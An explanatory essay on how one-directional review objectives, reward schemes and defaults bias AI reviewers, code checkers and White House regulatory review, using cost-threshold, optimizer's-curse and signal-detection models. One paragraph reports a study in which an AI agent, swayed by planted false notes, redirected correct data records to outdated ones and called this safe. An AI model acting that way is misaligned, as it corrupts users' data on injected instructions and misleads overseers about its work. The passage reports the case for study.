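# How one-directional search objectives bias AI-assisted oversight tools

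## What a one-directional search objective is

Governments, companies and AI developers now use AI systems to review regulations, contracts, insurance claims, computer code and other AI systems in bulk. The results depend a good deal on the question asked. Suppose an agency gives a reviewer a thousand of its rules and asks, "Which of these rules should go?" The reviewer can list rules that cost too much or reach further than the law allows, but it can't answer that a rule is too weak. If the agency instead asks, "Which of these rules are at the wrong level, and in which direction?", the reviewer can report both kinds of problem.

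A one-directional search objective is an instruction, reward or form that lets a reviewer report only one kind of error. The opposite kind, which nobody has asked the reviewer to find, is the neglected direction. The question of which rules should go is one such objective, and a deregulator who works from it neglects rules that are missing or too weak. An inspector who may report only missing safeguards neglects excessive ones instead.

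The White House has put both sorts of question to American agencies. President Obama's *Executive Order 13563* of January 2011 required agencies to consider how to review existing rules that might be "insufficient, or excessively burdensome", and they could respond by expanding a rule as well as by trimming or repealing it. President Trump's *Executive Order 14219* of February 2025 gave agency heads sixty days to identify seven classes of regulation. All seven describe rules that go too far, such as those that rest on an unlawful delegation of power, impose costs on private parties that exceed their public benefits, or burden small businesses unduly. An agency could still propose a stronger rule through the ordinary process, but it would not learn from this review where one was needed.

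### Where the objective sits

The wording of the instruction is the obvious source of bias, but the answer form, the reward, or the rule for settling disagreement can also make a review one-directional, even when the instruction is neutral.

In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), AI judges check whether an answer cites documents that are still current, and return a verdict with a list of findings. The answer form requires a reason for each finding, chosen from a closed list: replaced, not yet published, not applicable, content error, unsupported, or other. Every reason except "other" is a complaint. The paper counts all complaints about correct answers separately, because the format of the question may cause some of them.

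Experiments on code review give more direct evidence that the form matters. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) found that AI models reject more correct code when the prompt also asks for an explanation and a fix. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated the experiment with six newer models and found a smaller effect. With corrected labels, the models rejected 3.7 per cent of correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 5.9 per cent when also asked for an explanation and a fix.

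A reward can bias a search even when the wording of the objective stays the same. Suppose an employer pays a reviewer for each fault that someone later confirms and deducts nothing for wrong flags. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), a standard paper on decisions with unequal costs, shows that if a false alarm costs no more than correctly passing a sound item, the best policy is to flag everything. Elkan considers such costs unreasonable because a mistake ought to cost more than a correct answer. But a pay scheme, or a scoring rule used to train an AI model, can create these costs for the reviewer even when the employer's own costs are reasonable.

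A search objective can also be one-directional in which side must prove its case when people disagree or the evidence is thin. Deletion is "the default case" in HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), papers from the US housing department on an AI tool for eliminating rules. Staff who disagree with the tool must write three or four sentences to keep a section but about one to delete it. Defaults of this kind can override evidence that the reviewer has already found. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a study of AI agents facing false accusations, describes an agent that had moved six current data files into archive storage and recorded their locations correctly. Notes left for the agent then alleged that it had earlier approved wrong locations, and told it to point the records at a different folder by default if it had no confirmation. The agent read both sets of files and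 confirmed that its own were current and the others out of date. It redirected the records anyway, and described this as the safe response to unconfirmed work.

### Counting the errors

A false flag is a sound item that the reviewer reports as faulty, and a missed case is a faulty item that the reviewer passes. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are faulty; recall is the share of faulty items that the reviewer flags. The base rate is the share of all items that are faulty before any review. (Usage varies. Jin and Chen treat "this code is correct" as the positive answer, so they write "false negative" for a false flag.)

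Farrag's error rates make a convenient illustration. Applied to 1,000 programs with a base rate of 10 per cent, they give roughly these counts:

| | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs flagged | 99 | 99 |
| Missed cases | 1 | 1 |
| False flags | 33 | 53 |
| Sound programs passed | 867 | 847 |
| Recall | 99% | 99% |
| Precision | 75% | 65% |

The richer form adds 20 false flags and barely changes recall. It may still be worth using, because it also gives the developer about 92 repairs that pass the tests. The base rate also matters. If only 10 of the 1,000 programs were faulty, the reviewer using the richer form would flag about 68 programs, 58 of them sound.

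High recall alone is weak evidence of skill, since a reviewer that rejects nearly everything will catch nearly every fault. Mahmud's *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve AI models on hardware designs. All but one of the models missed at most 3.5 per cent of the faulty designs, yet the share of correct designs they rejected ranged from 2 to 59 per cent. Models also rejected some faulty designs for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the weaker reviewers, correctly explained the defect in only 41 per cent of the faulty designs.

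To count false flags, a tester needs clean controls, meaning items that somebody has established to be sound. These are hard to find, and when supposedly sound items contain errors, a reviewer that correctly flags them can appear to be raising false flags. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a study of AI judges that check answers against source texts, people re-examined 25 apparent false flags and found none that were genuine. Most of the answers contained some other error, or the label was mistaken. The sample is small, so the true share of genuine false flags could still be as high as about 12 per cent. Farrag found the same problem on a larger scale when 79 programs that had passed an audit as correct turned out to have defects.

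### Why a low threshold is a different thing

A reviewer who flags on slight suspicion is not thereby one-directional. Often that reviewer is just being rational about costs. Let p be the probability that an item is faulty, and count correct decisions as free. Flagging the item then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false flag), because the flag is wrong only if the item is sound. Passing it has an expected cost of p × C(missed case). Flagging is cheaper when

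p > C(false flag) / [C(false flag) + C(missed case)].

With equal costs the threshold is 50 per cent. As missed cases become more expensive, it falls.

Suppose that a false flag wastes $50 of a developer's time and a missed fault costs $950 to fix later. The threshold is then 50 / (50 + 950), or 5 per cent. The reviewer should flag a program with an 8 per cent chance of being faulty, even though it is very probably fine, because flagging it costs $46 on average (0.92 × $50) and passing it costs $76 (0.08 × $950). At a 3 per cent chance, flagging costs $48.50 and passing costs $28.50, so the reviewer should pass the program. Elkan's example is a bank that declines a large card payment which is most likely legitimate. *From Data to Decision* (2025) applies the same formula to failures in optical networks, where an undetected failure can be critical and a false alarm is comparatively minor.

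The formula needs accurate inputs, including a probability, for which AI reviewers' stated confidence is often a poor substitute. In *RTLReviewBench*, Gemma 4 reported full confidence on 224 of 228 designs. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes a practical workaround, which is to try many thresholds on cases with known answers and keep the one with the lowest total misclassification cost.

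The harm from a false flag can be just as hard to measure. When a reviewer removes a sound rule, most of the loss is the good the rule would have done, which nobody records. Elkan counts such a forgone benefit as a cost like any other, provided that the analyst measures every entry in the cost table from the same baseline. This is easy to get wrong, as Elkan shows with a published credit dataset. Its cost table assigns 1 to refusing a good borrower and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash position is the same after either refusal.

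A one-directional objective limits which kinds of fault a reviewer can report, so it can't be fixed by changing the threshold, which only sets how much suspicion the reviewer needs before reporting one. Suppose a rule has a 15 per cent chance of being too strict and a 35 per cent chance of being too weak. An agency that asks only about excess, with a sensible threshold of 10 per cent, will flag this rule for removal. The reviewer has applied the formula correctly, but the formula allows only two answers, "too strict" and "sound", so the 35 per cent chance that the rule is too weak is counted as "sound". Even a reviewer that never made a mistake about excess would leave every weak rule unchanged.

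In practice the two are often confused, because a one-directional instruction also tends to lower the threshold for flagging. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI models the same code with different wordings of the task. A request to "verify this code meets security standards" suggests a routine check, while "identify security threats" suggests a search for problems. Contextual cues, including task wording, changed recall and the false-flag rate by nearly equal amounts, while precision stayed within a narrow range. The models often switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" without being able to identify the actual vulnerability. They flagged code more readily but were no better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. A user may want a lower threshold, but in this case nobody had chosen it by weighing the harm of missed vulnerabilities against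 the harm of false flags.

### The case for looking in one direction

There are good reasons to run a one-sided search anyway, and people do it all the time in fields that take error seriously.

One argument for a one-directional objective is that specialists find more. The exact version of this in statistics is the one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in only one direction, while a two-tailed test looks in both. *Voxel-Based Dose–Toxicity Modeling for Predicting Post-Radiotherapy Toxicity* explains that, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the one-tailed test needs a result of 1.645 standard errors and the two-tailed test needs 1.96. If the true effect is 2.5 standard errors in the expected direction, the lower threshold raises the chance of detecting it from about 71 per cent to about 80 per cent. But the one-tailed test cannot detect an effect in the opposite direction, however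 large. The gain comes from moving the whole allowance for false alarms to one side, which doubles the false alarm rate on that side from 2.5 to 5 per cent. A human or AI specialist may be more skilled, but some of their extra findings will come from a lower threshold.

Telling a reviewer to look for faults can also be a sensible way to offset an existing tendency to accept wrong answers. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small AI models as judges of other models' answers, found that 60 to 65 per cent of the errors made by its three best judges came from accepting a wrong answer.

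One failing input is enough to prove a function wrong. Farrag describes a model that rejected a function for computing the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The model traced the inputs 35 and 21 through the code and showed that the function would keep calling itself with the same values for ever, which a developer can confirm by running the code on those inputs. No number of working inputs could have proved the function right, so it makes sense to spend the whole effort looking for one that fails.

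The most ambitious defence of one-directional search accepts that each reviewer is partial and relies on an opponent to correct for it. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gave the economic argument. Suppose an organisation can reward investigators only according to its final decision. An investigator who looks for evidence on both sides may well find some on each, in which case the findings cancel, the organisation leaves things as they are, and the investigator earns nothing for the extra work. Two advocates with opposed causes avoid this problem because each gains by finding whatever helps their own side. *Partisan Advocates* (Kim, 2014) adds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial experts, especially in a system of opposed advocates. Both arguments are about a contest, so an organisation that hires only one advocate gets a partial search with no opponent to correct it.

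The structure of the problem can also cover errors in the direction that isn't searched. Financial auditors often test assets and expenses only for overstatement, and liabilities and income only for understatement. Garrett (2012), an accountancy tutor answering a student online, confirms that these tests also indirectly check for errors in the opposite directions. This works because double-entry bookkeeping matches every debit with a credit. If a company understates what its customers owe, it will usually have understated its sales too, and the test on income should pick that up. In a body of regulations, by contrast, a rule that is too weak does not produce a matching rule that is too strict somewhere else.

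If neither an opponent nor an identity covers the neglected direction, the defence of a one-directional search depends on that direction not mattering to the decision. *How do you design randomised trials for smaller populations?* makes this case for one-sided tests of new treatments. Doctors will not use a treatment that turns out to be harmful or to do nothing, so the trial need not tell the two apart. A regulator does need to tell "about right" from "too weak", because it would leave the rule alone in the first case and strengthen it in the second. Prior knowledge can sometimes justify searching in one direction instead. *Determining the power of a 1-sided z-test* says that a one-sided test makes sense when theory is strong enough to fix the expected direction, while researchers who are still exploring commonly use two-sided tests so as not to miss a surprise. An agency could appeal to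 this if it already had good evidence that its rules erred almost entirely towards excess, but that evidence would need to come from a review that was free to find the opposite.

Finally, somebody who gains nothing from the flags has to be able to check them with reasonable effort. Fields differ most in how much effort this takes. A developer can run a failing input in seconds, but an economist may need weeks to assess a claim that a housing rule costs more than it is worth, and an AI reviewer can produce hundreds of such claims in an afternoon.

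## How one-sided search misleads even when the reviewer is accurate

A small mathematical model can separate the effects of a one-directional objective from those of poor judgement. In the model, each item in a large collection, such as an agency's rules, has a right level of strictness. A rule's deviation from that level, d, is positive if the rule is too strict and negative if it is too weak. Across the collection, d follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Rules are therefore as likely to be too strict as too weak, and about two thirds of them lie within σ of the right level.

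In the model, the collection's score is its mean squared error, the average of d². Squaring makes one deviation of 2 as bad as four deviations of 1, and a rule that is too weak as bad as one that is too strict by the same amount. Before any review, the mean squared error is σ².

### A perfect reviewer who corrects only excess

Suppose a reviewer measures d without error and moves every rule that is too strict to its right level. Those rules account for half of the squared error, so the review cuts it from σ² to 0.5σ². An equally accurate reviewer who could correct in both directions would cut it to zero. The remaining half is due to *blindness to the neglected direction* and comes entirely from weak rules that the reviewer examined but had no way to report.

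The review also moves the average. Strict and weak rules used to balance out, and now only the weak ones deviate. The new average is

E[min(d, 0)] = −σ / √(2π) ≈ −0.40σ,

where E means the average over all rules, and min(d, 0) equals d for a weak rule and 0 for any other. Half the rules are now right, and the other half are still 0.80σ too weak on average. This is *one-way drift*, and it has happened without a single wrong correction. An inspector who may only add safeguards would produce the mirror image, with an average 0.40σ too strict.

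The drift does harm only if the rules' effects add up. If each rule governs a separate industry, the average doesn't matter, and the review has simply fixed half the errors. Suppose instead that 100 rules all limit pollution in the same river, and that the fish respond only to the total. Before the review, the errors largely cancel, and the total is typically about 10σ from where it should be (the standard deviation of a sum of 100 independent deviations). Afterwards, the total is about 40σ too weak, four times further from the right level, even though every correction was accurate.

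These results assume a balanced collection. If the rules begin σ too strict on average, the mean squared error starts at 2σ², and the same reviewer removes 96 per cent of it, leaving the rules only 0.08σ too weak on average. One-sided search therefore misses little when nearly all the faults lie on the side it searches. The results also assume that excess and shortfall do equal harm. If excess does four times as much harm as an equal shortfall, correcting only excess removes 80 per cent of the harm even in the balanced collection.

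Few agencies can correct everything they find. Suppose an agency has enough staff to amend 10 per cent of its rules. If it picks the largest excesses, it will amend every rule more than 1.28σ too strict and remove 0.32σ² of squared error. If it picks the largest deviations of either sign, it will amend every rule more than 1.64σ from the right level and remove 0.44σ². The one-sided list does worse because it includes rules that are moderately too strict and omits rules that are far too weak. To remove 0.44σ² by correcting excess alone, the agency would have to amend about 20 per cent of its rules.

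A reviewer who specialized in excess and worked twice as fast would close that gap. It would also nearly close if excess were four times as harmful, because about 95 of every 100 corrections should then go to strict rules anyway.

### Noisy measurements and inflated totals

Real reviewers have to estimate d, how far a rule is from the right level. Their measured deviation is m = d + e, where e is measurement noise with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, unrelated to d. The measurements are unbiased, so the errors average out over the whole collection. If σ and τ are both 1, the variances add to 2, and m has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The reviewer flags every rule whose measured excess is above 1.41, about 159 rules in 1,000.

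In the part of a bell curve that lies more than one standard deviation above the mean, the average value is 1.525 standard deviations above the mean. The average measured excess of the flagged rules is therefore 1.525 × 1.41, or 2.16. Their true excess is smaller. A rule can reach the list because it is too strict or because the reviewer overestimated it, and most flagged rules owe their place to some of each. For any given measurement, the best estimate of the true deviation is λm, where

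λ = σ² / (σ² + τ²).

In *Decision System Engineering*, a model of how errors travel through panels and review systems, Arbuzov (2026) defines the reliability of a score, λ, as the share of its variance that reflects true quality. Here λ is one half, so the true excess averages 1.08. If each unit of excess costs the public $1 million a year, the agency will announce savings of $342 million from its 159 rules, but the actual savings will be $171 million. About 13 of those rules were already too weak.

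These totals are inflated, and an agency that acts on them does further damage. If it loosens each flagged rule by the full measured excess, those rules go from 1.08 too strict on average to 1.08 too weak. Because σ and τ are equal, this replaces each rule's deviation with a measurement error of the same typical size, so the rules' squared error doesn't fall. Loosening each flagged rule by half the measured excess would cut that squared error by 72 per cent.

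The general effect is the optimizer's curse, a name that comes from Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that if people choose the option with the highest estimated value, they should expect it to fall short of its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. The proof is short. Let V stand for an option's estimated value and μ for its true value. Call the chosen option c and the truly best option b. Then

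V(c) − μ(c) ≥ V(c) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b).

The left-hand inequality holds because no option is truly better than b, and the right-hand one holds because no option has a higher estimate than c. Nobody selected b for its estimate, so V(b) − μ(b) averages zero. The disappointment V(c) − μ(c) therefore averages zero or more.

The disappointment can be large. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints Smith and Winkler's examples, in which all the options have the same true value and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. On average, the chosen option's value falls short of its estimate by 0.85 when there are three options and by 1.54 when there are ten. Real differences between the options shrink the effect. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of the 0.22 printed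 in their original paper.

The result also applies to a reviewer who flags items above a threshold instead of choosing a single winner. Marks (2013) showed in *The Satisficer's Curse* that overvaluation arises whenever somebody accepts an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse makes estimates of what the choices are worth over-optimistic but doesn't imply that the choices are bad. In the model, halving every measurement leaves the order of the rules unchanged, so the agency's list may be the best one available even though its total is double the truth. That no longer holds when some rules are harder to measure than others, because the list fills up with rules whose costs are merely uncertain. If the noise for one class of rules has a standard deviation of 2, the same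 threshold flags 26 per cent of them instead of 16 per cent, and the true excess of those flagged averages only 0.55.

In Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy, the analyst treats each estimate as noisy evidence and combines it with a prior estimate, which in this model means multiplying by λ. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from. A one-directional search makes that question harder to answer, because calculating λ requires the spread of measurements over the whole collection, and the reviewer doesn't report the rules that came out as too weak. The right adjustment also depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of the same bias in randomised experiments, finds that the best correction for estimating a winner's value can differ from the best correction for limiting regret about the choice.

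An agency can avoid needing λ by measuring the flagged rules again and counting only the new results. The new errors did not affect which rules were flagged, so they average zero, and the new measurements give the true 1.08.

Averaging several reviewers also helps, if their errors are independent. Twelve independent reviewers would cut the overstatement from 100 per cent to about 8 per cent. But Arbuzov points out that language models trained on the same data may share much of their bias, and averaging can't remove a shared error. If the correlation between reviewers' errors is 0.9, twelve reviewers reduce error only about as much as 1.1 independent ones, and the total would still be about 91 per cent too high.

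None of this deals with a reviewer that is systematically wrong. In *What causes post-decision disappointment?*, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2021) separately estimate how much systematic bias and selection bias contribute to the shortfall. If an agency's cost model adds 0.5 to the excess of every rule, measuring again with the same model will add 0.5 again. Only a comparison with actual outcomes, or with a method that doesn't share the fault, will reveal the error.

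### Repeated reviews

One-way drift stops after a single round if the reviewer is perfect, because no excess remains, but noise in the reviewer's measurements keeps it going. Suppose a rule starts at exactly the right level and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1. In each round, if the reviewer measures any excess, the agency loosens the rule by that amount, and otherwise it does nothing.

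Let xₙ be the rule's deviation after n rounds and eₙ the noise in round n. The reviewer measures xₙ₋₁ + eₙ, and subtracting that amount from the rule leaves it at −eₙ. So the rule either stays where it was or falls to −eₙ, whichever is lower. Starting from zero, this gives

xₙ = −max(0, e₁, e₂, …, eₙ).

The rule ends up too weak by the size of the reviewer's largest overestimate of it. One large overestimate weakens the rule permanently, because no later measurement can raise it again. The expected overshoot is 0.40 after one round, 0.68 after two, 1.17 after five, 1.54 after ten and 1.87 after twenty, and it keeps growing more and more slowly. The ten-round figure matches Smith and Winkler's result for ten options because both are the average of the largest of ten errors.

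A reviewer who corrected the full measured deviation in both directions would also do harm. This would leave the rule at −eₙ after every round, which is right on average but has a squared error of 1. The one-directional reviewer does better after one round, with a squared error of 0.5, but by the tenth round its squared error is about 2.7, while the two-directional reviewer's is still 1. A single one-sided review of a sound rule can therefore do less harm than a two-sided one, but an ongoing programme of one-sided reviews does more.

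The drift continues only if each round brings new measurement errors. If the agency reuses the old data, the reviewer repeats its old error and finds no further excess, so the drift stops at 0.40. Rerunning an AI reviewer with new wording or a new version of the model takes little effort and produces new errors. The calculation also assumes that the agency acts on any measured excess. If it acted only on measurements above 2, the expected overshoot after ten rounds would fall from 1.54 to about 0.49.

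The other way to cancel the drift is to make the rule stricter again, which a channel for reporting that a rule has become too weak would do. If rules also tend to grow stricter between reviews for other reasons, the drift will level off instead of continuing. Whether such a counterweight exists matters a good deal for a regulatory budget renewed every year or an AI code reviewer that runs on every revision, because both repeat the review.

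### Over-flagging

Many reviewers report only whether an item is faulty. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 rules are excessive. An agency's reviewer finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 950. The agency then urges the reviewer to miss as little as possible, and it finds 98 per cent of the excessive rules but wrongly flags 30 per cent of the others.

| | Before urging | After urging |
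|---|---|---|
| Excessive rules flagged | 45 | 49 |
| Missed cases | 5 | 1 |
| False flags | 95 | 285 |
| Precision | 32% | 15% |

The reviewer has found four more excessive rules at the price of 190 more false flags.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study people such as radiologists and airport screeners, explains what has changed. Faulty items tend to look more suspicious than sound ones, but the two groups overlap. A reviewer's sensitivity, written d′ (unrelated to the deviation d), is the distance between the two groups' average suspiciousness, measured in standard deviations. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) explains that, because of this overlap, a reviewer who lowers the threshold for flagging items will miss fewer faulty ones but also flag more sound ones.

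*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, a study of what people perceive when their attention is elsewhere, gives the standard formula:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false-flag rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Before the urging, d′ is 1.28 − (−1.28), or 2.56. Afterwards it is 2.05 − (−0.52), or 2.57. The reviewer is no better at telling excessive rules from sound ones, and only the threshold has moved.

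The urging still pays if a missed case costs more than about 48 times as much as a false flag. For a developer with a $50 false flag and a $950 missed fault, as in the earlier example, it would cost $9,500 to save $3,800. *Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias*, a study of monkeys given an attention drug, gives a formula that, with correct decisions free, restates the earlier cost threshold and shows the base rate separately:

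β = [(1 − α) / α] × [C(false flag) / C(missed case)],

where α is the base rate. The reviewer should flag an item when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a faulty item as from a sound one. With a base rate of 5 per cent and that developer's costs, β is 19 × (1/19), or 1, and the original reviewer, with its 95 false flags, has exactly the right threshold. If the two errors cost the same, β is 19, and a reviewer of equal ability should catch only about 28 of the 50 faulty items, with about 7 false flags.

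*Over-flagging* means flagging past the point where the extra finds are worth the extra false flags. A reviewer can raise many false flags without over-flagging. It happens only when the evidence doesn't fully separate sound items from faulty ones and the reviewer's threshold for flagging is too low, given the harm from missed faults and false flags. Rewarding confirmed faults without penalizing wrong flags, as described earlier, encourages such a threshold.

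Like task wording, an assistant's account of its own work can accidentally shift an AI reviewer's threshold. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five AI models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Some recommendations were correct and others broke one of the user's requirements. The experimenters varied the assistant's account of how it had reached its recommendation, from no account to a detailed one full of claims of verification. The reviewers caught at least 99 per cent of the faulty recommendations throughout and their sensitivity barely changed, but their false-flag rate rose from 39 to 60 per cent with the more detailed accounts.

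False flags rose from 58 to 96 per cent for Qwen3-Next, but only from 22 to 30 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A user could not have filtered out Qwen3-Next's mistakes by its stated confidence, which averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a sound recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. The experiment covered only 19 tasks, and the evidence of each fault was always in view, so we can infer little from it about hidden faults.

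Prompt length and training have similar effects. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that longer and more detailed prompts made AI judges much stricter at comparable accuracy. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, also mainly shifts the threshold. Telling the reviewer how rare faults are may not correct this, because models often adjust by the wrong amount, as Laubrock (2026) found in *Represented but misread*. When asked whether a person or an AI had written a text, most instruction-tuned models adjusted to a stated base rate more than the arithmetic warranted, while models without that tuning adjusted too little.

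The rarity of targets also affects people's judgements, and the effect depends on feedback. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which searchers missed 10 per cent of common targets but 30 to 40 per cent or more of rare ones, mostly because they required stronger evidence before reporting anything. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead lowered their threshold as true examples grew rarer and began to count borderline cases.

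Repeated one-sided reviews are particularly prone to that second pattern, because each round makes excessive rules rarer. If an agency corrects the 45 excessive rules its first reviewer found, 5 remain. A second round with the same error rates but independent errors would flag 4 or 5 of them along with about 100 sound rules, so only around 4 per cent of its flags would be correct. If nobody tells the reviewers which flags were wrong, they may also lower their threshold for flagging rules as excessive ones become rarer.

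A second check can correct much of this. Suppose the agency passes the 334 flags from the urged reviewer to a second reviewer with 90 per cent recall and a 10 per cent false-flag rate. If the second reviewer's errors are independent of the first's, it will confirm about 44 of the excessive rules and 29 of the sound ones, which raises precision from 15 to about 61 per cent. A second reviewer built on the same model as the first would confirm many more of the false flags.

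## White House review of regulations and one-sided cost-benefit analysis

Before an American agency can publish a significant new rule, it must send the draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small unit within the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). President Reagan introduced this review in 1981 with an order whose first aim was to "reduce the burdens of existing and future regulations". In 1993, President Clinton replaced that order with Executive Order 12866, which later presidents of both parties have kept.

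OIRA normally has 90 days to finish its review. It can send a draft back for more work, and the agency can't publish the rule while OIRA's objections stand. An agency head who disagrees can appeal to the president through the vice president, though the Center for Progressive Reform's *Time to Stand Up and Be Counted* expresses doubt that many do.

If a rule will affect the economy by $100 million a year or more, the agency writing it does a cost-benefit analysis. The agency estimates the cost of complying and how much death, illness or damage the rule will prevent, then puts a dollar value on the prevented harm where it can. OIRA's staff check the analysis. In *OIRA's Dual Role and the Future of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2020), Stuart Shapiro, a former OIRA analyst, describes their other job as being the president's eyes and ears.

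On paper, the objective looks in both directions. Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, notes in *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs* (2013) that agencies must try to maximize net benefits, meaning benefits minus costs. Suppose an agency could write a pollution limit in four ways, with these invented figures in millions of dollars a year:

| Version | Cost | Benefit | Net benefit |
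|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50 | 200 | 150 |
| Medium | 150 | 450 | 300 |
| Strict | 400 | 600 | 200 |
| Very strict | 800 | 700 | −100 |

A reviewer who wanted the highest net benefit would push every draft, including the weak one, towards the medium version. A reviewer who asked only whether benefits exceed costs would stop the very strict version and pass the other three. A reviewer who also asked whether a cheaper version would do better would trim the strict version to medium, but would still pass the weak one. The dispute over OIRA is largely about which of these reviewers it resembles.

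### Which way the changes went

David Driesen, a professor of environmental law, tried to settle this by looking at what OIRA had asked for. For *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis Neutral?* (2006), he used a sample from the GAO, the audit office of Congress, to avoid choosing the cases himself. The GAO had examined 85 rules that OIRA finished reviewing between June 2001 and July 2002, all from the main environmental, health and safety agencies, and found that OIRA had significantly affected 25 of them. Driesen used agency files, court decisions, reports from environmental groups and interviews with officials to work out which way OIRA had pushed each rule.

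OIRA did not ask for a stricter rule in any of the 25 cases. In 24 of them, every change it sought would have weakened or delayed some protection. The exception was a rule on foreign aircraft repair stations, where the disputed provision had no discernible effect on safety. Some of the changes were large. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had proposed that 69 power plants in sensitive areas reuse their cooling water, which would have cut the number of fish killed by up to 98 per cent. OIRA persuaded the agency to adopt a much cheaper and weaker requirement.

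If OIRA had been as likely to strengthen a rule as to weaken it, the chance of 24 weakenings in a row would be about one in 17 million. OIRA therefore clearly tended to weaken rules, at least in that year and under that administration. It is harder to say whether it was wrong to do so. If 95 per cent of the faulty drafts were too strict, a neutral reviewer would produce the same run 29 per cent of the time. An agency might also open with a stricter draft than it wants because it expects OIRA to bargain it down.

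A better test is whether OIRA's requests were consistent with the agencies' cost-benefit analyses. Agencies had completed an analysis for only six of the 25 rules. Benefits exceeded costs in all six analyses, but OIRA sought a weaker rule or opposed the rule each time. In three of these cases, it did not seem to dispute the agency's conclusion.

Driesen treats this as strong evidence of bias, but a rule whose benefits exceed its costs isn't necessarily set at the right level. In the table above, the strict version passes the cost-benefit test but does worse than the medium one. Driesen acknowledges that OIRA may have thought a laxer cooling-water rule would yield more benefit per dollar.

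The case of tyre-pressure warnings is more informative, because the record included a direct comparison of a strict standard and a weak one. After the recall of more than 14 million Firestone tyres, Congress required cars to have a warning system for under-inflated tyres. The road safety agency proposed a system that monitored all four tyres. OIRA argued that a weaker standard would save more lives by encouraging manufacturers to fit anti-lock brakes. The agency disagreed but adopted the weaker standard. A federal appeals court then struck it down, because the record showed that the stricter standard would save more lives and be more cost-effective.

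In the snowmobile case, OIRA failed to follow up evidence that a stricter rule might be better. EPA had proposed to halve snowmobile pollution and estimated that fuel savings would be more than double the cost of compliance. OIRA asked for more alternatives, a dollar value for the environmental benefits, and an account of which models might leave the market. EPA settled for a 30 per cent cut in carbon monoxide. It later put the health benefits of the whole rule, which also covered other engines, at $8 billion against costs of $210 million. That 38 to 1 ratio is a good reason to check whether a stricter rule would have been better, though it doesn't prove it, and Driesen found no sign that OIRA checked.

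OIRA did support some strict rules. In 2004 it backed tight limits on emissions from off-road diesel engines, for which EPA estimated benefits of about $80 billion a year and costs of about $2 billion. The diesel rule is consistent with Driesen's claim that review works as a "one-way ratchet", which can leave a rule as it is or weaken it but doesn't strengthen it.

For the other 19 rules, the agencies had put no dollar value on the benefits before OIRA's review. OIRA therefore had no completed cost-benefit analysis to respond to in those cases, so the study is better evidence about OIRA's behavior than about cost-benefit analysis itself. Cost-benefit analysis can also be used to show that a rule is too weak. Driesen accepts that this happened in 1985, when EPA used it to justify tighter limits on lead in petrol from small refineries. The savings on fuel and vehicle maintenance alone came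 to $1.1 billion, nearly twice the estimated cost, so the agency could make its case without putting a dollar value on any health effects.

Ten years later, Driesen (2016), in *Assessing the Obama Years*, told Congress that OIRA had favoured laxer standards under every administration. He relied mainly on the earlier article but added evidence of delay. Historically, about two reviews a year had lasted more than twelve months, but 47 did so in 2013 and 8 in 2015. Delay also favours weaker regulation, because the old standard, or none, applies in the meantime.

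### Rules that nobody proposes

Driesen's sample contains only rules that agencies chose to write. Nicholas Bagley and Richard Revesz argue in *Centralized Oversight of the Regulatory State* (2006) that the larger bias lies outside that sample, because OIRA waits for agencies to submit drafts. If an agency neglects a serious hazard and submits nothing, OIRA could not find the missing rule even if it treated every draft it received fairly.

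Their examples come from EPA. The Clean Air Act told the agency to keep a list of hazardous air pollutants, but it added only seven in two decades. Congress responded in 1990 by listing 189 itself. EPA also set limits on only 23 drinking water contaminants in twelve years before Congress ordered it to regulate another 83 within three. In the terms used earlier, these were many missed cases, and they came to light because Congress could look where OIRA did not.

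Bagley and Revesz add that OIRA later approved many of the resulting rules. This is some evidence that the rules were worthwhile, but it doesn't prove that they had positive net benefits, as Bagley and Revesz conclude. The executive orders apply the cost-benefit test only as far as the law allows, and by then Congress had made many of these rules compulsory.

Courts don't fill the gap. A judge can strike down a rule that is arbitrarily weak, but the Supreme Court has held that an agency's decision not to act is presumptively unreviewable. Congress could intervene, but it has other priorities.

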